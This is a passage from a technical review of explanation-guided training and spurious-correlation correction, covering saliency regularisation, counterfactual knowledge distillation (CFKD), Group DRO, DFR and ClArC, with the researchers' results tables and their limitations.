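| A trained saliency model | 94.7% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 94.5% |

Highlights made little difference on reviews like those in training but often helped on other reviews. The largest gain is uncertain because standard training varied by 6.8 points between runs on the long reviews. Some versions hurt performance, such as the trained saliency model with a cross-entropy loss, which reached only 74.7% on the long reviews.

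Joshi and colleagues also tested the network on film reviews paired with versions that people had edited to change their meaning. The network classified both the original and its edits correctly in 81.3% of cases with attention and 81.5% with input times gradient, up from 73.9%.

Highlighting each training example by hand may not be necessary. Marking every word that appears in general lists of sentiment words worked about as well on reviews from other sources. This suggests that a rough idea of which words matter is enough, but none of these comparisons used random highlights, so they can't rule out the kind of regularisation that Shrestha and colleagues found.

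### The map changes but the reliance mostly doesn't

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked whether such training makes a network rely more on the highlighted words. They used the same kind of language model, film reviews and loss as Joshi and colleagues, but ran each method 15 times instead of three.

They guided training with one of three saliency methods: top-layer attention, which covers only the last layer; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers; or input times gradient, which also depends on the whole network. After training, they computed saliency maps with all three methods and with others not used in training, including ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the layers.

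If the network has learned to rely on the highlighted words, all the maps should change. If only the map used in training changes, the network probably satisfies the explanation loss while using much the same features as before.

The next table gives the AUC, from 0 to 100, for using saliency to tell highlighted words from other words. The last column gives the average F1 score on four sets of reviews from other sources, calculated from Ferreira and colleagues' figures. The "Forced" rows come from a second experiment.

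| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Guided by attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
| Guided by rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| Guided by input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 90.4 |
| Forced, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
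| Forced, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Forced, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 82.0 |

Guiding by attention more than doubled the attention map's agreement with human highlights. Agreement rose slightly for ALTI and hardly changed for the other maps. Ferreira and colleagues also measured attention layer by layer and found that agreement had risen only in the top layer.

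This can happen because earlier layers have already mixed the words together before information reaches the top layer. Suppose the position for "dull" holds dull + 3 × horror. If the top layer gives this position all its attention, the map highlights only "dull", but the output depends three times as much on "horror" as on "dull". The explanation loss is then low even though the classifier still relies on the genre.

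The other two methods are harder to satisfy in this way because they use all the layers. With ordinary guidance, they hardly changed any map, including their own. The researchers had chosen the settings by classification performance, which favoured a weak explanation loss.

In the second experiment, they minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a limit, set close to the lowest value they could reach by training on the explanation loss alone. Constraining rollout or input times gradient now raised agreement with the human highlights on every map, which is much better evidence that the network relied on the highlighted words. But F1 on reviews from other sources fell below standard training, by 2 points with rollout and 8 with input times gradient. Constraining the attention map still left most of the other maps unchanged.

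F1 also fell on test reviews from the training source, from 94.4 to 91.1 with rollout and to 91.6 with input times gradient. The limit may be too strict, since highlighted words are not always enough to judge a review, and a milder one might work better. The experiment covers only one task and one pretrained model.

The gains from ordinary guidance were small, at most about one point on average. They came partly from fewer runs doing badly on new sources, and there was little sign that the models relied more on the highlighted words. Regularisation could also explain this pattern, and testing random highlights would be a good way to check.

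### Checking a network after its saliency map has been optimised

Once training has optimised a saliency map, a sensible-looking map is weak evidence about what the network uses. The attention-guided classifier scores 78.6 when judged by its top-layer attention, which might suggest that it relies on much the same words in a review as people do. Under DecompX it scores 58.4, within 0.1 of its score before guidance. An auditor needs a method that was not used in training, preferably one that covers every layer, or a test that changes the input.

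Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, describe a test for visual question answering. They run the network on all the objects in a picture, on only the relevant objects, and on only the irrelevant ones. The network passes if its answer for the full set of objects stays the same when it is given only the relevant ones and changes when it is given only the irrelevant ones.

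In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) applied this test to a version of GQA with shifted answers. A standard network answered 44.6% of the questions correctly but passed the test on only a third of those. Some failures may occur because a picture with most of its objects missing is unlike those the network was trained on. Still, the result suggests that a network can often get the right answer on a shifted test without relying on the right objects, so accuracy on such tests is also limited evidence that it relies on them.

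They then built a stricter test by changing the relevant object in the network's input, for example from a cat to a dog, while keeping the question the same, so that the correct answer changed too. The network's accuracy was 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the altered ones. After training with corrected and inserted objects, and with no saliency term in the loss, it reached 41.7% on the original questions and 64.4% on the altered ones. Some of that gain probably comes from the altered objects always matching the answer, as the corrected training objects do.

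Training can also improve a network's result on an input test without making it much more accurate on shifted data. With the uncertainty term alone, VisFIS cut the network's average confidence on unimportant regions from 55% to 4%, but accuracy on shifted data rose by only 1.5 points. The network may partly have learned to recognise the artificial values that replace hidden regions. Across many networks, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, and adding their three input tests did not improve the prediction of shifted accuracy. An auditor should therefore change the input in ways the network did not meet in training, such as swapping one object for another if training only blanked objects out.

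## Counterexamples from generative models, and a comparison with group-based methods

An auditor who swaps objects in an image has to guess which features the network relies on. A counterfactual explanation requires less guesswork because it edits the image until the classifier's prediction changes, showing which edit was enough to change it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, CFKD, that turns these edits into training data.

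It arose from a problem in toxicity testing, which requires counting ovarian follicles in rat tissue. A follicle is "primordial" if it has a single ring of granulosa cells and "growing" if it has more. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size does not determine the stage. Saliency maps from a trained network did not show how it told the two apart. When the researchers edited images to change a classifier's answer, the follicles grew or shrank, suggesting that the classifier relied on size. Saliency maps can't show this because they only mark locations, as Sourget and colleagues found with the optic disc.

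### From a blond woman to a blond man

Take a classifier for blond hair, trained on celebrity photographs in which very few of the blond people are men. CFKD works as follows:

1. An explainer edits each image until the classifier switches to the other class.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, compares the two images and judges whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
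4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle can repeat.

Suppose the explainer starts from a photo of a blond woman and searches for an edited version that the classifier labels "not blond". It removes her makeup and makes the face more masculine until the label changes, but the hair is still blond. The teacher rejects the edit as a "false counterfactual", and the image, which now shows a blond man, is added to the training set with the label "blond". It counts as a factual input because only the spurious feature has changed. This process doesn't require anyone to know in advance that the classifier uses gender.

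If the edit does change the hair colour, it is a "true counterfactual". The 2023 version adds these images too, with the new label "not blond". The pseudocode in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds only the false counterfactuals, although the text still describes adding both kinds. Delzer and Bender explain that true counterfactuals are less useful because a classifier that relies mainly on gender will seldom change its prediction when only the hair changes. A true counterfactual therefore often changes both hair and gender, which produces a dark-haired man, and the training set already has many images of dark-haired men.

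### How the explainer edits an image

Editing an image by following the classifier's gradient usually adds faint noise that means nothing to a person. A generative model keeps the edits realistic. The 2023 version used an invertible model, which maps each image to a list of numbers and back, and searched among those numbers until the classifier gave the new class a probability of 0.8. It didn't stop at the decision boundary because training on images there would do little to change the classifier.

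The later version uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in small steps. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) describe the explainer in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. Each update to the image z is

z ← z − γ ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε)

where ε is added noise, d is one denoising step, γ is the step size, and f̂ is a smoothed copy of the classifier's score for the current class. After each update, the explainer restores some regions to their original pixels to keep the edit small. It stops when the score from the original classifier falls below a threshold. It can then look for a second edit, with the changes it made in the first one blocked.

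On simple images of a square against a background, the full method changed the classifier's answer in 100% of attempts. This fell to 2% without the smoothing and 48.5% without the diffusion model. Most of the edits that succeeded without the diffusion model failed to change the answer of a retrained copy of the classifier.

### Who judges the edits

Most of the experiments replace the human teacher with an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This makes large tests possible, but a user who had such data could train on it directly, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. Another substitute for the human teacher compares the edited pixels with a mask of the core feature. People can also judge clusters of similar edits at once.

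In a test on the square images, human, oracle and mask-based teachers all improved the classifier, and the oracle did best. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. This shows that the teacher's judgements matter, but random answers are a harsh control because they fill the training set with wrong labels.

The teacher's judgements also help with choosing when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals:

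feedback accuracy = accepted edits / all edits

If the teacher accepts 60 of 200 edits before retraining and 170 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.85. In a 2023 test where brightness predicted hair colour perfectly, feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased data both rose, while ordinary validation accuracy fell. But the measure depends on the explainer, because the teacher has nothing to reject if the explainer never finds an edit that exposes a spurious feature.

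### Results on five datasets

The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of label and spurious feature. Each of the first four datasets has 1,000 images, and the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of them. As a control, Bender and colleagues also added images that the same diffusion model had altered without guidance from the classifier.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Uncorrected | Unguided edits | CFKD |
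|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | Layers of cells | Size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

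Extra generated images account for little of the gain, except on Smiling, where they account for 11.8 of the 28.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the guided edits and the teacher's judgments. The classifier may also have learned things from the oracle that are unrelated to the spurious feature. CFKD improved accuracy even when the training data had no planted correlation. The researchers attribute this to other, unknown confounders, but the additional correctly labelled images could also explain the improvement.

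CFKD still worked when the planted correlation was perfect and the rare groups were empty, as Chang and colleagues' method did on Waterbirds.

The gains were smaller with a strong pretrained network. On Camelyon17, a simple classifier on top of UNI, a large model for tissue images, rose from 70.6% to 75.2% with CFKD, while a small network trained from scratch rose from 55.3% to 78.7%.

CFKD also depends heavily on its explainer, and an explainer that works in one setting may not work in another. With an older explainer called ACE, accuracy on Smiling was 79.4%, about the same as with the new one, but accuracy on Squares and Camelyon17 did not improve. With another, FastDiME, accuracy on Squares reached 88.1%, which removes about three-quarters of the errors. Yet in the paper on the explainer, where the classifier started from pretrained weights, FastDiME slightly increased errors on the same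 kind of images.

### Group DRO, last-layer retraining and ClArC

The main rivals need group labels, which record whether the spurious feature is present in each image. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of the average loss ℓ(θ; x, y) in g

In practice, Group DRO trains on every group at each step and gives more weight to groups whose past losses were high. It also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, which gives small groups more weight without changing the gradient of each group's loss. With C = 1, the added term is 0.05 for a group of 392 images and 0.35 for a group of eight. A large network can still memorise the eight images, so Group DRO needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

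Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. It retrains only the last layer, using a set with equally many images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this set, which should preferably consist of images that the network has not trained on.

The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods look for a direction v in one of the network's internal layers that corresponds to the spurious feature. One way to find it is to take images of a single class and subtract the average activation without the feature from the average with it. The projective version, P-ClArC, replaces each activation a with

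a − v(v · a − v · z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the feature. Suppose the first number in an activation represents hair colour and the second represents gender, with a = (3, 5) and z = (2, 1). If v is exactly (0, 1), the result is (3, 1), so gender moves to its reference value and hair colour is unchanged. If the estimate is off and v is (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.72, 1.96), and most of the information about hair colour is lost too.

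RR-ClArC ("right reason") adds a penalty to the training loss instead:

λ (v · ∇ₐ f(a))²

Here f(a) is a weighted sum of the output scores. The penalty resembles Ross and colleagues' 2017 penalty but uses a marked direction instead of marked pixels, so it can also target a colour cast or a difference in size. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* tested a penalty of this kind on artefacts in medical images.

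### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared these methods on small datasets where few images break the spurious link. They used the five datasets above, with two versions of each except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, it appears in half the images of one class and almost none of the other.

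Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so each rare group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in total. Every method started from the same biased network, and the group-based methods received the true group labels. The table shows average group accuracy on the test images.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
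|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
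| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine and was the only method to improve much on Blond. The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. On Squares, Delzer and Bender also tested reliance directly by varying the brightness of the square and the background separately and plotting the classifier's predictions. The symmetric classifier's predictions depended almost entirely on the background before correction and mostly on the square after CFKD.

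The ranking looks different on medical images. The next table gives averages calculated from Delzer and Bender's results, with the two versions of Camelyon17 and Follicles as the medical datasets.

| Method | Average group, all nine | Worst group, all nine | Average group, medical | Worst group, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% | 67.7% | 33.1% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% |
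| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 77.6% | 65.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 79.3% | 49.6% |

CFKD's large lead comes from the squares and the celebrity photographs. On the medical images, it was less than two points ahead of Group DRO on average and almost 16 points behind on the worst group. With only three datasets, this pattern could easily change, but the medical images are the closest to the study's intended applications.

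Asymmetric Camelyon17 accounts for much of this. CFKD left average accuracy unchanged there and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The edited tissue looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether an edit had turned healthy tissue into cancer.

Bender is an author of both CFKD and the comparison, and Delzer is an author of the 2025 paper. Most of the comparison's results for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on the symmetric datasets and Follicles are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the comparison isn't an independent replication. It also leaves out the original 2017 gradient penalty, so it can't show whether penalising a direction works better than penalising pixels.

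Some choices in the comparison put the group-based methods at a disadvantage. DFR had to reuse training images, usually 32 in total, and the network already classified almost all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had already fitted its training data.

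CFKD, on the other hand, used an oracle trained on balanced data. The explainer made four edits per training and validation image, so a human teacher would have to judge up to 4,000 pairs for each set of 1,000 images. At five seconds a pair, that would take about five and a half hours. Labelling gender or hospital in the original 1,000 images would probably be quicker, if someone already knew which feature to label.

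### Group labels from clustered saliency maps

When nobody has labelled the spurious feature, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) tries to recover the labels from the classifier's saliency maps. It measures the similarity of two maps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as

exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

and uses these similarities to place the images on a plot where similar maps are close together. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a spurious feature. If one cluster of "smiling" images has maps centred on the watermark, for example, those images get the label "watermark".

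Delzer and Bender got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and a real user might not.

The labels were almost perfect on symmetric Squares. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. It tended to group Blond photographs by background colour instead of gender, and on symmetric Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar, which by chance appeared in only one class. The background colour and the black bar may have been real spurious features, but they were not the ones the test measured.

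The next table shows average group accuracy with true labels, followed by accuracy with SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% | 79.6% |
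| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% | 83.9% |

Accuracy usually fell with SpRAy labels, but RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points on symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels are nearly the same. Better labels can't explain a gain that large, so the choice of model probably does.

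### Choosing a model with two examples of the exception

Validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data can make a badly biased network look accurate. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of the balanced test images. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rule of thumb to set the strength of their penalty, but most methods have more settings to choose.

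Delzer and Bender chose settings for the group-based and ClArC methods by average group accuracy on the validation images. This measure is better in principle, but when a rare group has only two images, one mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5.

A long search can end with a network that did well on the validation images only by luck. For example, a network that is right on half of the images in each of two rare groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images right. If someone tries 100 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 99.8%.

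In the experiments, the selection process sometimes missed a better network. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC network scored 76.6% in testing, while another, with the direction calculated differently, would have scored 81.1%. On Smiling with SpRAy labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 best candidates would have roughly matched the best result with true labels, but a much worse one had higher validation accuracy. This problem affects RR-ClArC most because its results are very sensitive to its settings, including a penalty strength that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10 million. Group DRO and DFR have few settings, so there are fewer chances to pick a network that did well in validation by luck.

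CFKD avoided the two-image problem by using feedback accuracy, which is based on the oracle's verdicts on hundreds of edited validation images. This is an advantage of the method if a human expert can give equally reliable verdicts. It also means that CFKD had better information than the other methods for choosing its final network in this comparison. Each dataset had only one biased starting network, so differences of a few points between methods may not recur in another run.

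### Results from other research groups

Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks with mixed results. In some, standard training matched or beat specialised methods. To their knowledge, none of the benchmarks includes CFKD or RR-ClArC.

Müller and Berens also tested rebalancing on its own, by repeating images from rare groups. In their training data, the spurious feature matched the label 95% of the time. The table shows AUC, on a scale from 0 to 100, for test sets where this link is reversed. The last two methods in the table split the network's internal features into one part for the label and another for the spurious feature, and penalise statistical dependence between them.

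| Training | Digits, line thickness | Chest X-rays, patient's sex | Retinal scans, added filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Mutual information penalty | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation penalty | 98 | 85 | 98 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone recovered nearly as much performance as the best methods. The training images came from a collection of about 100,000, so the rare groups probably had far more than eight images. Repeating the same eight photographs would give a network much less to learn from, so CFKD's new images may be more useful when data are scarce.

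Rebalancing did leave more information about the patient's sex in the features for the disease than the combined method. A simple classifier could identify the sex from those features 67% of the time after rebalancing, compared with 54% after the combined method and 85% after standard training. The rebalanced network may not use all of that information, since its AUC was almost the same as the combined method's.

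Müller and Berens didn't test any explanation-based methods, so their results don't show whether CFKD would beat rebalancing on a larger dataset. The closest evidence is the comparison of eX2L with Group DRO, in which the saliency penalty seemed to add little.
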